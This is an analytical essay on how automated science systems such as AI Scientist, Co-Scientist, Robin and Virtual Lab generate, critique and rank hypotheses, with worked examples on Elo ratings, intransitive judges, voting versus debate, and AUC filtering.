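All these tests used human-written papers with finished experiments and compared the reviewer's verdicts with human decisions. They don't show how well the reviewer would judge an untested hypothesis, or whether it would identify a better explanation of the same results.

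The paper on two-branch networks is an example of the second problem. Claude had written that the method worked because one branch handled the overall shape and the other handled detail. Lu and colleagues doubted this and thought the network might instead resemble a *mixture of experts*, a common design in which several sub-networks divide the work between them in whatever way helps. This is a strong rival in the sense used earlier because it also explains the improvement but makes a different prediction, that two branches with identical inputs should do about as well.

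The automated reviewer recommended rejecting the paper, with an overall score of 5. It requested more theoretical justification, more varied data and less computation, all reasonable requests. It also questioned how the step that enlarges the local branch's input worked, which came close to identifying a real programming error, because that step had no useful effect. But it did not propose another explanation for the improvement. It also criticised an "autoencoder aggregator" as unclear, though this appears in neither the idea nor the published code changes.

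### Version 2 chooses between experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a system that writes its own starting program. The first version planned up to five experiments and ran them one after another, which often led to short-sighted research. The second version uses a *tree search*, which lets it continue an experiment in several ways, return to an earlier attempt and abandon those that look unpromising. Each *node* of the tree is one attempt, with its plan, code, results, plots and critical comments.

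The search has four stages. The system first builds a simple baseline, then tunes its settings until it trains reliably on at least two datasets, then investigates the research idea, and finally runs ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what each contributes. At the end of each stage, a model chooses the most promising node as the starting point for the next.

Two of these stages, baseline tuning and ablation, provide some protection against weak rivals. Tuning the baseline makes the comparison fairer, because a new method can look impressive beside a badly tuned baseline, just as a hypothesis can beside a strawman. The ablations test whether the proposed component causes the improvement. If the result is just as good without it, that is evidence against the original explanation. Ablation is the closest step to Platt's procedure in either of Sakana's versions, although it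 tests the favoured explanation only against the possibility that the component makes no difference.

Within a stage, GPT-4o chooses which working node to extend, based on its performance figures, the course of training and the quality of its plots. The system sometimes picks a faulty node instead and tries to repair it. OpenAI's o3 criticises the code and results, with instructions to find the biggest problem and suggest a fix. The prompt printed by Lu and colleagues also includes the instruction "Never criticize the lack of statistical rigor", because the system deals with that later by repeating experiments with different random starting values and calculating the average and spread. By then, GPT-4o may have chosen a branch whose high score was partly luck. Repeating that branch's experiments can reveal this, but it will not recover a better branch that GPT-4o passed over because of an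 unlucky run.

GPT-4o also acts as the vision critic. It checks every plot for missing legends, unclear labels and misleading presentation. If it finds a problem, the system marks the whole node as "buggy", the same label it gives to a program that crashed. Later, GPT-4o checks whether the captions in the paper match the figures. These checks should catch a graph with nonsensical axes, but a well-drawn graph can still support the wrong explanation.

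The choice of the research idea is much less elaborate. The o3 model writes a proposal that has to differ from its earlier ones, and must search the literature at least once before finalising it. In the reflection rounds, it considers the proposal's quality, novelty and feasibility, and is told to "stick to the spirit of the original idea" unless there are glaring problems. This rules out replacing the idea with a rival, which would sometimes be the most useful outcome of criticism. The required format has a field for risks and limitations but none for alternative explanations.

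The tree search therefore selects among ways of carrying out one idea, and most of the criticism helps make that idea work. When Sakana submitted papers to a workshop, people chose the most promising outputs at each stage. The automated reviewer reads the paper only after the research is over. *The more you automate, the less you see*, an outside audit of such systems, does not list peer review among the second version's stages. Lu and colleagues mainly use the reviewer for measurement. They report, for example, that its scores rise with newer models and with more experiments per paper.

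### Robin's pairwise rankings

Robin relies on three specialised agents. Crow writes short literature reviews, Falcon writes long ones, and Finch analyses laboratory data. OpenAI's o4-mini generates the hypotheses, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges them. Unlike Co-Scientist, Robin therefore uses generator and judge models from different companies. Nature Asia's press release on the published version lists the same two models.

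For macular degeneration, Robin read 151 papers and proposed ten possible disease mechanisms, each with an *assay*, a laboratory test that models the mechanism in cells. Crow wrote a report on each one. Claude compared the reports in pairs, and the winning proposal was to measure how well retinal cells engulf debris. Robin then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drugs that might improve this ability. Falcon wrote a report on each drug, and Claude again made comparisons in pairs.

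Robin compares every possible pair when there are 25 hypotheses or fewer, so ten assays require 45 comparisons. Thirty drugs would make 435 pairs, so Robin picks 300 at random, and each drug appears in 20 on average. Because the selection is random, a drug that loses its first few comparisons is as likely as any other to be picked again, whereas Co-Scientist gives early losers lower priority.

The ranking comes from the *Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives every hypothesis a strength, and the chance that one beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two:

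P(A beats B) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A drug with strength 3 should beat a drug with strength 1 three times out of four. The program fits the strengths to all the results at once, so the order of the comparisons doesn't matter.

Robin can consider rival explanations mainly when it compares assays, because all 30 drugs depend on the mechanism that wins. The judge's prompt includes simplicity and a quick readout as criteria alongside biological relevance, so a mechanism can lose because it is hard to study, as in Co-Scientist's tournament. Robin then generates no drugs for the losing mechanisms, so the laboratory results cannot correct the choice.

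Crow's reports may make this comparison less critical than it could be. Crow is instructed to "make a compelling argument" that each proposal's mechanism is central to the disease, and then to list the assay's strengths and weaknesses. This gives no proposal an unfair advantage, but the judge reads ten one-sided cases for ten mechanisms, because Crow is never instructed to argue that a mechanism is merely a consequence of the disease.

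Robin has no agent that only criticises. For the drugs, Falcon does much of the criticism, because its report must cover each drug's history, mechanism, expected effect in the assay, strengths and weaknesses. The judge is instructed to give the highest priority to existing evidence, followed by mechanism, safety, feasibility and novelty, and to treat known failures as a strong reason against a drug. It must name a winner and a loser.

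These priorities favour drugs that already have some support in the literature. Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had proposed Y-27632 and found that its search had turned up a single paper in which the drug helped retinal cells from human donors engulf debris. Finding such a paper and connecting it to a disease is useful for reusing existing drugs, but a hypothesis without such evidence would probably rank low even if it was correct.

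One of the top five candidates combined two substances, AICAR and TUDCA, although the published prompt for generating drugs forbids combinations. The team ran the experiments with an earlier version of Robin and later simplified it into a fixed sequence of steps, so the original prompt may have been different. If it was the same, both the generating model and the judge failed to apply a simple rule.

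### How well Robin's judge matches experts

Ghareeb and colleagues asked specialists to compare pairs of Robin's drug hypotheses. They then gave the results to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the drug judge's prompt with the aim of matching the specialists' preferences. This brought human judgement into the ranking, which a second model with a generic prompt could not have done.

On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 for two random selections of ten from 30 candidates. The paper does not specify whether the team tested the judge on new comparisons or on those Gemini had used to write the prompt. If they were the same, the test partly measures how well Gemini summarised the answers. Agreement on the top ten also does not show whether the judge and the experts would have chosen the same five drugs for the laboratory.

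The team also presented identical pairs more than once. Claude chose the same hypothesis 88% of the time and the human experts 61%, where random choices would agree 50% of the time. The experts evidently found many of these decisions close, which limits how much any judge could agree with them. Claude's consistency makes the ranking more reproducible but not necessarily more accurate, since a judge that always chose the longer report would be perfectly consistent.

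### How laboratory data return to Robin

After an experiment, the scientists upload the data and specify the kind of analysis they want, and Finch writes and runs the code. Finch's results can vary from run to run, partly because biological data require judgement, for example about which cells to exclude as dead or damaged. So Robin can run ten separate analyses of the same data and combine them into a consensus. As with Sakana's five reviews, this reduces random variation but not errors that every run repeats. Finch also depends heavily on specialists to write its instructions.

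Robin uses the findings to propose follow-up experiments and a new set of drugs. After the first round it recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632, and it later proposed ripasudil, a related drug. The findings add information that neither o4-mini nor Claude could have supplied, but only about the mechanism Robin has already chosen.

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later system, which eight of Robin's ten authors also worked on, as an AI scientist for autonomous discovery. The term "AI scientist" does not imply that a system has a critic or ranks hypotheses, since Sakana's systems are also called AI scientists but do not run a tournament.

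### The critic in Stanford's Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab organises its agents like a research group. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes a principal investigator agent that sets the agenda and sums up discussions, specialist agents such as an immunologist and a computational biologist, and a scientific critic agent that examines assumptions and looks for errors. The agents challenge each other's reasoning and gradually converge on a strategy. People provided high-level oversight, did the laboratory experiments and wrote about 1% of the text. That percentage is a poor measure of their influence, because a short instruction can determine the whole project.

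The critic takes part while the group is still forming its plan, when objections are easier to act on, whereas Sakana's reviewer assesses the finished paper. But the discussion is meant to reach agreement, and the principal investigator agent decides how to summarise it. If the group drops an alternative along the way, the system does not rate it separately or compare it with the final plan later.

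The project aimed to design *nanobodies*, small antibody fragments, that bind to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. According to *The impact of artificial intelligence on biomarker discovery*, the agents decided to modify existing nanobodies instead of designing them from scratch. These competing strategies could both succeed, so the agents did not have to choose between rival explanations. The system then generated candidate sequences, modelled how they would fit the viral protein and estimated how strongly they would bind. It could use these calculations to choose candidates regardless of how well an agent argued for them, and laboratory tests followed.

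### Who proposes and who judges

In the table, "same model" means that the model proposing an idea also judges it.

| System | Who proposes | Who judges | Same model? | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, first version | One of several models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The proposing model scores ideas and checks novelty; GPT-4o reviews papers | Yes for ideas; for papers, only if GPT-4o wrote them | Literature search, experimental results |
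| AI Scientist, second version | o3 | o3 reflects on ideas and criticises code; GPT-4o chooses branches and checks plots; o4-mini reviews papers | Yes for ideas; no for branches and papers | Literature search, public datasets, experimental results |
| Co-Scientist | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.0, in reviews and a tournament | Yes | Web search, databases, feedback and hypotheses from scientists |
| Robin | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in pairwise comparisons | No | Literature reports, expert preferences in the drug judge's prompt, laboratory data |
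| Virtual Lab | Principal investigator and specialist agents | A critic agent objects; the principal investigator agent sums up | Unclear | Structural modelling, human oversight, laboratory tests |

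## What a tournament rating can and cannot measure

An Elo rating turns a hypothesis's wins and losses into a single number. A model judge picks the winners, so the rating tracks scientific merit only as far as the judge's preferences do.

### One match

Before a match, the two ratings give each side an *expected score*, which is its predicted chance of winning:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

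After the match, the system compares this prediction with the result, which is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (result − expected score of A)

Suppose a new hypothesis starts at 1200 and is compared with one rated 1400. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If K is 32, a common value in chess, a win raises its rating by 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, to 1224, and the other hypothesis drops to 1376. If the new hypothesis had lost, as predicted, its rating would have fallen by only about 8 points.

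These formulas are based on the Bradley-Terry model, which Robin also uses. In this model, a hypothesis's chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of the two hypotheses. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis et al., 2025) converts strengths to Elo ratings by multiplying their base-10 logarithms by 400. A lead of 400 points therefore means ten times the strength, and a lead of 200 means about 3.2 times. Against an opponent with a 200-point lead, the newcomer's chance of winning is again 1 in 4.2, or 0.24.

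Robin estimates the strengths of all the hypotheses at once, while Elo updates two ratings after each match. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) describes Elo as a step-by-step way of estimating the same model. Both methods assume that one number per hypothesis is enough to predict every match. The predictions depend only on the differences between these numbers, so a starting value of 1200 is arbitrary.

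### Why the average stays at 1200

The loser of a match gives up as many points as the winner gains. If every hypothesis starts at 1200, the average rating therefore stays at 1200, however many matches they play and however many new hypotheses join the pool. This should hold for Co-Scientist if it uses the standard update and keeps every hypothesis in the pool. If it removed the losers, the average rating of the remaining hypotheses would go up, even though none of them had improved.

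Suppose that half of the 100 hypotheses came early in the run and half came late. If the late ones now average 1260, the early ones must average 1140. The judge therefore tends to prefer the late ones, which may be better science but may also be better written or better adapted to the critics' feedback. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* interprets rising ratings during a run as a measure of improving quality, which is reasonable only if the judge tends to prefer better hypotheses.

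Weak opponents also inflate a rating. If a system adds 50 strawmen to a pool of 50 serious hypotheses and the strawmen fall to an average of 1100, the serious hypotheses rise to an average of 1300, even though nobody has changed them or compared them with anything better.

Even if the judge chose winners by flipping a coin, one hypothesis would end up with the highest rating. With K at 32 and 100 hypotheses that have each played a few dozen matches, about two thirds of the ratings would fall within 55 points of 1200 by a rough calculation, and the highest would be near 1330. A top rating of 1330 might therefore be luck. Readers would need to know K, the number of matches and the spread of the other ratings to judge how likely that is.

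*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes an Elo rating as a measure of relative skill within a given pool of players. A hypothesis rated 1500 in one run is therefore not necessarily better than one rated 1400 in another. Comparing the two runs would require their hypotheses to play each other, or at least some of the same opponents.

### Better writing, same science

A small constructed example shows how ratings can climb when only the writing improves. A system proposes a hypothesis and then rewrites it four times. Each version is clearer and more confident than the last, but the mechanism, the evidence and the predictions stay the same. All five versions are therefore equally likely to be true. The judge prefers each version to the one before it in 64% of matches, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. If the ratings settle before each new rewrite arrives, they look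 like this:

| Versions in the pool | Rating of the original | Rating of the newest version | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1150 | 1250 | 1200 |
| 3 | 1100 | 1300 | 1200 |
| 4 | 1050 | 1350 | 1200 |
| 5 | 1000 | 1400 | 1200 |

The best rating rises by 50 points with every rewrite, and by the end the judge prefers the newest version to the original ten times out of eleven. A plot of the best rating over time would look like steady progress. The plot would be identical if each rewrite had instead corrected a scientific mistake and the judge had preferred the corrected versions at the same rate.

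*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* notes that the system does not directly optimise the rating. But it does so indirectly, by revising the top-rated hypotheses and feeding the judges' criticisms back to the writing agents.

### Preferences that go in a circle

A single rating per hypothesis cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such preferences are called *intransitive*, and they can arise without any mistake. Suppose a judge picks whichever hypothesis is better on at least two of three criteria:

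| Hypothesis | Evidence | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| B | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| C | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Three hypotheses can beat one another in a circle when a judge compares them on several criteria. For example, A may beat B on evidence and feasibility, B may beat C on evidence and novelty, and C may beat A on novelty and feasibility. Each criterion gives a consistent order, and the circle appears only when the judge combines them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers this kind of explanation for some of the apparent incoherence of language models. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) also allows for genuine circles when answers excel in different ways, but treats most circles as random errors worth filtering out. A genuine circle in a hypothesis tournament would be useful to the scientist because it would show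 that the choice depends on which criterion matters most, but the final ranking hides it.

Hamilton and colleagues show that if the win probabilities and match schedule stay fixed, and the schedule connects all the players, exactly one set of ratings gives every player an expected change of zero. But they also prove that for any judge whose preferences do not fit the Elo model, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

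The choice of which hypotheses to match can change their ratings substantially, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, all three hypotheses settle at 1200. If A never meets C, the ratings settle at about 1391 for A, 1200 for B and 1009 for C. If A never meets B, B comes first and A comes last, and if B never meets C, C comes first.

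A mild form of the problem exists even when the order is consistent. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, Elo implies that A beats C 90% of the time. If the judge prefers A to C in only 80% of matches, the order is still clear, but the ratings depend on how often each pair meets.

This matters for Co-Scientist, whose schedule changes with the ratings because it gives priority to new and highly ranked hypotheses. Hamilton and colleagues assume a fixed schedule, but suggest that their result helps explain why ratings may never settle when the schedule adapts. Robin chooses pairs at random, regardless of the ratings.

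Xu and colleagues measured how often model judges make circular judgments, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare language models' answers to a varied set of instructions, showing it each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts. Its judgments were circular on about 4% of instructions when one of the three models being compared was clearly the best and another clearly the worst, and on 8.5% when all three were close in quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of how close the models were. Three coin flips would produce a circle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than guessing.

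Position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, partly caused these circles. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some circles on instructions where the order of the answers never changed its verdict. Letting the judge declare a tie made circles more common, so Co-Scientist's rule against draws may help.

These judges are old, but newer ones still have the problem. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports violations of transitivity in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These percentages can't be assumed to hold for research hypotheses, which are longer and harder to judge. The increase among close competitors is more relevant, because strong rivals are close competitors by definition. A tournament may therefore be least reliable when ranking strong rivals, which is where a scientist most needs help.

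When Xu and colleagues averaged the verdicts over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 ranked models, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A language model can be compared on many instructions, so its occasional odd results cancel out. A tournament of hypotheses gets less of this averaging because each hypothesis is judged only on its own text.

Developers can check for circles without knowing any right answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend an old statistic called the *coefficient of consistency*:

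coefficient = 1 − (number of circular triples / largest possible number)

A judge whose choices contain no circles scores 1, and one that picks winners at random scores close to 0 in a large pool. The calculation also works when some pairs never meet, as long as the missing pairs are random. Robin's 300 random comparisons among 30 drugs should contain about 1,300 triples in which all three pairs met, which is plenty for an estimate.

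A judge could rank items without contradicting itself within a run and still produce a different ranking each time, so Pokharel and colleagues also measure how closely the rankings from separate runs agree. They tested three models on deciding which homeless households or emergency patients should get help first. Llama was the most consistent within a run, but Qwen gave the most similar rankings from one run to the next.

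Neither check can detect consistent bias in a judge, as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a judge that always picked the more fashionable disease mechanism would pass both.

### What pairwise comparison does well

There are still good reasons to compare hypotheses in pairs. One, which Lyu and colleagues give for EvoScientist's tournament, is that the judge doesn't need a calibrated scale.

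Rankings also agree slightly better with human votes when each model faces many opponents. A popular way of ranking language models compares each one with a single fixed opponent. Xu and colleagues instead compared every pair of models in a round-robin tournament and computed ratings with the Bradley-Terry method. The correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.950 to 0.964 by one measure and from 0.821 to 0.863 by another. The gain is modest, but the judge and the answers were the same in both cases. They also tested a schedule that matches each new model with opponents near its own level, which performed almost as well with about 5 opponents instead of 19 in a pool of 20.

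The main attraction of a tournament is that it can do much better than chance even with a mediocre judge. In a knockout tournament of 16 hypotheses, one of them correct, picking winners at random would find the correct one 6% of the time. A judge that prefers the correct hypothesis in 65% of its matches would carry it through all four rounds 18% of the time. If a majority of eleven such judges decided each match, and their errors were independent, the correct hypothesis would win 53% of the time.

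All of this assumes that the correct hypothesis is among the 16.

### Errors that more votes cannot remove

The jump from 18% to 53% comes from voting. Eleven independent judges who are each right 65% of the time produce a correct majority about 85% of the time, because the majority is wrong only when at least six of them are wrong about the same match. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves more generally that, with enough independent voters, the correct answer will almost certainly win if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other answer, even if each chooses it less than half the time.

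Now suppose that the eleven judges all make the same errors. The majority is then right 65% of the time, the same as a single judge. The correct hypothesis again wins the knockout tournament 18% of the time, even though each match takes eleven judgments instead of one.

Real judges probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all eleven share a false belief that makes them wrong on 20% of matches, and each is independently right 81% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right in 65% of matches overall, and the majority is right in about 79%. Adding more judges cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%, and the remaining errors all favour the shared belief. A hypothesis that contradicts this belief will lose nearly every match it ought to win, by unanimous vote.

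Unanimous votes are therefore poor evidence when they all come from one model. How much errors overlap, within one model or between different models, has to be measured.

Voting can also reduce accuracy. If eleven independent judges are each right only 35% of the time, as might happen when a correct hypothesis sounds implausible, the majority will be right 15% of the time.

### Debate compared with voting

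Discussion might correct shared errors if one participant points out what the others have missed. Choi and colleagues tested how much it adds. Five copies of the same small language model answered a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and revised its own, for two, three or five rounds, and a vote decided the final answer. The team compared this with a vote on the first answers. The table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense.

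| Model | Single copy | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The averages overstate how well voting did on some subjects. With Qwen, voting led because of its results in arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, the best form of debate matched or slightly beat it. With Llama, voting was ahead on five of the seven benchmarks. It is fair to conclude that debate usually added little and sometimes did harm in mathematics.

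Earlier studies had often found that debate outperformed voting. Choi and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to how a program extracts the final answer from a model's text. On school mathematics, debate scored 75% and voting 67% with an older extraction method. When the researchers told the models to mark their final answers clearly, debate scored 89% and voting 94%.

They also offer a theory of why debate adds so little. It represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its count. After each round, the agent adds one to the matching count for every answer it sees, including its own. Suppose five agents each start with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. On average, three of the five answer correctly, which changes the counts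 to 6 and 4 and leaves the probability at 0.6. If four are right, the probability rises to 0.7, and if only two are, it falls to 0.5, but the average over all possible outcomes is still 0.6.

Under the theorem, each agent's belief in the correct answer is a *martingale*, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. A vote after the debate can be slightly less accurate than a vote before it. In the example, a majority of the five agents is right 68% of the time before the round and 67% after it, because all the agents have now updated on the same lucky or unlucky set of answers.

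The theorem assumes that agents update by counting answers and ignoring the arguments for them, so a good objection has the same weight as a bad one. If real models can recognise a good objection, their accuracy should rise during a debate. The proof cannot rule this out, so whether it happens has to be judged from the measurements.

Those measurements mostly support the theory. Qwen's average accuracy per agent stayed at about 80% over five rounds on medical questions. Two exceptions were formal logic, where Qwen's accuracy fell from 49% to 40%, and arithmetic, where Llama's rose from 63% to 70% after one exchange. Debate and voting again performed similarly in further tests with a larger Qwen model and with three GPT-4 agents.

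The theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, itself included. This holds when identical agents all see each other's answers. It can fail when each agent sees only its neighbours' answers in a line or a ring, although in practice the ring came close. It can also fail when the agents differ. If they still have identical total counts and all listen to each other, the group's pooled belief remains a martingale, but individual beliefs may drift. In one test where agents had different roles, such as doctor and programmer, debate reached 84% on medical questions, compared with 82% for voting. A single difference of this size is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that discussion helps more when the participants differ.

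Debate helps much more when something favours correct answers. Choi and colleagues tried a version in which an agent that found the right answer kept it for good, and accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. This method requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used on an open research question. But outside evidence could have a similar effect if it made agents less likely to abandon a correct view. When the team used the majority's answer in place of the correct one, debate improved, but its average accuracy was still lower than a simple vote's.

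These results apply only loosely to Co-Scientist. The experiments mostly used questions with known answers and agents that first answered separately. In Co-Scientist's simulated debates, one model writes all the experts' parts, so there are no independent first answers to vote on. Choi and colleagues also did not study debates in which agents speak in turn. Still, every match ends in a choice between two hypotheses, so debate is easy to compare directly with voting. Google could use the same amount of computation as one simulated debate to produce several separate verdicts, take the majority, and test whether the vote or the debate more often picks the better hypothesis when the answer is already known.

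## Developers' own tests of Co-Scientist's critics and rankings

Developers can't count a judge's mistakes on an open research goal, because the right answer is still unknown. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) describes writing plausible hypotheses as a largely solved problem and deciding which are correct as a harder one. On open research goals, Google's developers used the system's own Elo ratings to measure quality. They also checked whether its ratings and reviews favoured the right answers on questions where those were known.

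The February 2025 version of *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports the rating tests but no ablations. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 at the time. A later version of the preprint adds ablations, some with Gemini 2.0 Flash and some with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results with the newer model may not hold for the system that produced the original study's hypotheses.

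### Ratings over the course of a run

The largest test covers 203 research goals. For each goal, Gottweis and colleagues divided the run into ten time buckets and, for each bucket, recorded the rating of the best hypothesis and the average rating of the top ten. Averaged over all the goals, both ratings rise as the run goes on.

According to the abstract of the February version, automated evaluations "show continued benefits of test-time compute, improving hypothesis quality". Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a problem, rather than during training. On this reading, a scientist who lets the system run longer gets better hypotheses.

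The rising curves are fair evidence that later hypotheses are better at winning matches. If revision had mostly made ideas worse, or if the system had run out of good ones early, the judge would have rated the late hypotheses lower. The top-ten average also rose, so it is unlikely that a few lucky winners produced the whole effect.

A pool's average rating stays fixed, so the curves can show only that late hypotheses did well against early ones, not whether they did so through better science or better writing.

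A simple way to separate the two would be to take the best hypothesis from the first and last buckets of each run, rewrite both to the same length and style, and show them to specialists who don't know which is which. The specialists could also say whether the hypotheses make different predictions. If most pairs described the same mechanism, with more detail in the later version, the extra computation would have improved the proposal without producing a new rival.

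### Fifteen goals and the experts' best guesses

The second test uses 15 open research goals chosen by experts, who also wrote "best guess" answers. Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with these guesses and with answers from other leading models, again by Elo rating. They report that Co-Scientist outperformed the other models and its results improved with more computation.

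A specialist's best guess is a kind of hypothesis that a tournament otherwise tends to lack, because it comes from outside Gemini and someone who knows the field believes it. If it contradicts Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis, the two could be strong rivals in the full sense.

But the scoring makes little use of this. The goals are open, so no one could check which answer was right, and a higher rating means that Gemini preferred one text to another. The criteria also reward detail and a workable experimental plan, which Co-Scientist spends much of its run adding. An expert asked for a best guess may well have written less, and so could lose despite having the better explanation.

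The amount of selection also differs. Co-Scientist generates many hypotheses and puts forward the ones its judge rates highest, while each expert's guess went through no such tournament. The comparison fairly reflects what a user would receive, but it is a poor test of whether the system reasons better than the expert, because the top hypothesis may owe part of its rating to luck. Gemini may also give higher ratings to text that resembles its own, a bias that other researchers have measured in controlled experiments.

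Besides using Elo, Gottweis and colleagues asked experts to rate outputs on 11 goals and had a panel of four language models judge the same outputs. Using a panel reduces the effect of any one model's biases, but not of any biases that all four share, such as a bias toward long, well-organised proposals.

The experts' guesses could still become useful evidence. As researchers settle some of the 15 questions, Google could count how often the higher-rated hypothesis was correct. Fifteen is a small sample, but even a handful of settled cases would be better evidence of correctness than the current ratings.

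### Ratings on questions with known answers

Gottweis and colleagues tested whether higher-rated answers are more likely to be correct by running the system on GPQA diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The system treated each question as a research goal, wrote many answers and rated them in a tournament. The team then grouped the answers by rating and calculated the share of correct answers in each group.

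On GPQA diamond, answers with higher ratings were more often correct. The top-rated answer to each question was correct 78.4% of the time. The benchmark has about 200 questions, so this figure has a margin of error of roughly six points.

This is the best evidence that the tournament's ratings carry some information about truth. It is also hard to attribute to easy questions. If easy questions had higher ratings, the groups would differ even with a useless judge, but each question presumably has its own tournament with the same fixed average rating, so easy questions would not be rated higher on average.

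The 78.4% depends both on Gemini writing correct answers and on the judge choosing them, so it doesn't by itself show how much the tournament contributed. If seven of every ten answers to a question are correct, picking one at random gives a correct answer 70% of the time. A better test would compare the tournament with simpler ways of choosing from the same set of answers, above all a majority vote. A vote takes almost no computation once the answers exist, and the experiments by Choi, Zhu and Li suggest that it is hard to beat.

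Judging GPQA answers is also easier than judging hypotheses for an open research goal, mainly because GPQA questions have known answers. A judge that can solve a physics problem can tell which of two solutions is right without weighing how well each is argued. Nobody can work out the answer that way for a new cause of ALS, so the judge has to rely on plausibility, which mostly means fit with the existing literature.

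GPQA also supplies the strong rival answers that Co-Scientist would have to generate itself on a real research goal. Only one of a question's four options is correct, so two answers that choose different options cannot both be right. The wrong options are usually tempting because the question writers wanted the questions to be difficult. A good result therefore shows that the judge can often choose between strong rivals when people provide them, but it does not show whether the system would have generated those rivals itself.

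Finally, a GPQA answer only has to be correct, while a research hypothesis also gets credit for novelty, and the most novel hypothesis is often not the most probable. A judge that is good at GPQA could therefore still choose a novel but wrong hypothesis over a correct but less original one without violating its instructions.

### What the ablations measured

The ablations test components of the system separately. Most of the correctness results are AUCs. The AUC is the chance that the critic gave a randomly chosen correct item a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

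| Component added | What the team measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Novelty score for published ideas, out of 10 | 6.14 | 2.38 |
| Web search | AUC for correctness on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| Meta-review guidance | AUC on recent papers | 0.521 | 0.597 |
| Meta-review guidance | AUC on GPQA | 0.629 | 0.634 |
| Evolution | Share of selected GPQA answers that were correct | 70.9% | 75.4% |

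The novelty result is by far the largest. All the ideas in that test came from published work, so a good critic should give them low novelty scores. Working from memory, the critic gave them an average of 6.14, as if they were moderately new. With search, the average dropped to 2.38.

That improvement is useful in practice, because a laboratory that trusts a critic without search could spend months repeating somebody else's experiment. It also shows that a model's judgment of novelty is unreliable without a search. This weakness is relevant to the first AI Scientist, whose model scored its own ideas for novelty before any literature check.

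However, a critic that gave every idea a 2 would do just as well on this test. The test would also need ideas that really are new, whose scores should stay high when the critic can search. Published ideas are also the easiest case for a search engine, because a matching article always exists.

Search made almost no difference to the critic's judgements of correctness. In that test, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, search raised the AUC from 0.643 to 0.651. This means that out of 1,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the critic would put eight more in the right order. The benchmark may partly explain the small gain, because GPQA's creators wanted questions that people could not answer by searching the web (the "GP" stands for "Google-proof"). Search might help more with a biological hypothesis that a published experiment contradicts, if the critic finds the experiment and recognises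 why it matters.

The two search results suggest that the critic is much better at telling whether an idea has been published than whether it is true. This makes sense, because the critic can show that an idea has been published by finding a matching article, but often has to reason from indirect evidence to judge whether it is true.

### How good a filter is an AUC of 0.63?

An AUC of 0.63 is better than chance, but it is probably a weaker filter than most people would expect. Suppose the system has written 100 hypotheses, ten of them correct, and a laboratory can test the 20 with the highest review scores. The table assumes that the scores of correct and incorrect hypotheses form overlapping bell curves of the same width.

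| Critic's AUC | Correct hypotheses in the top 20 | Wrong hypotheses that must pass if nine of the ten correct ones are to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (coin flip) | 2.0 | 81 of 90 |
| 0.63 | 3.3 | 71 of 90 |
| 0.90 | 7.6 | 27 of 90 |

With an AUC of 0.63, the laboratory would test about three correct hypotheses, compared with two from a random draw. That gain is worth having if experiments are expensive, but the laboratory would still miss the other six or seven correct hypotheses. By the same calculation, the improvement from search on GPQA would add only about a tenth of a correct hypothesis to the top 20.

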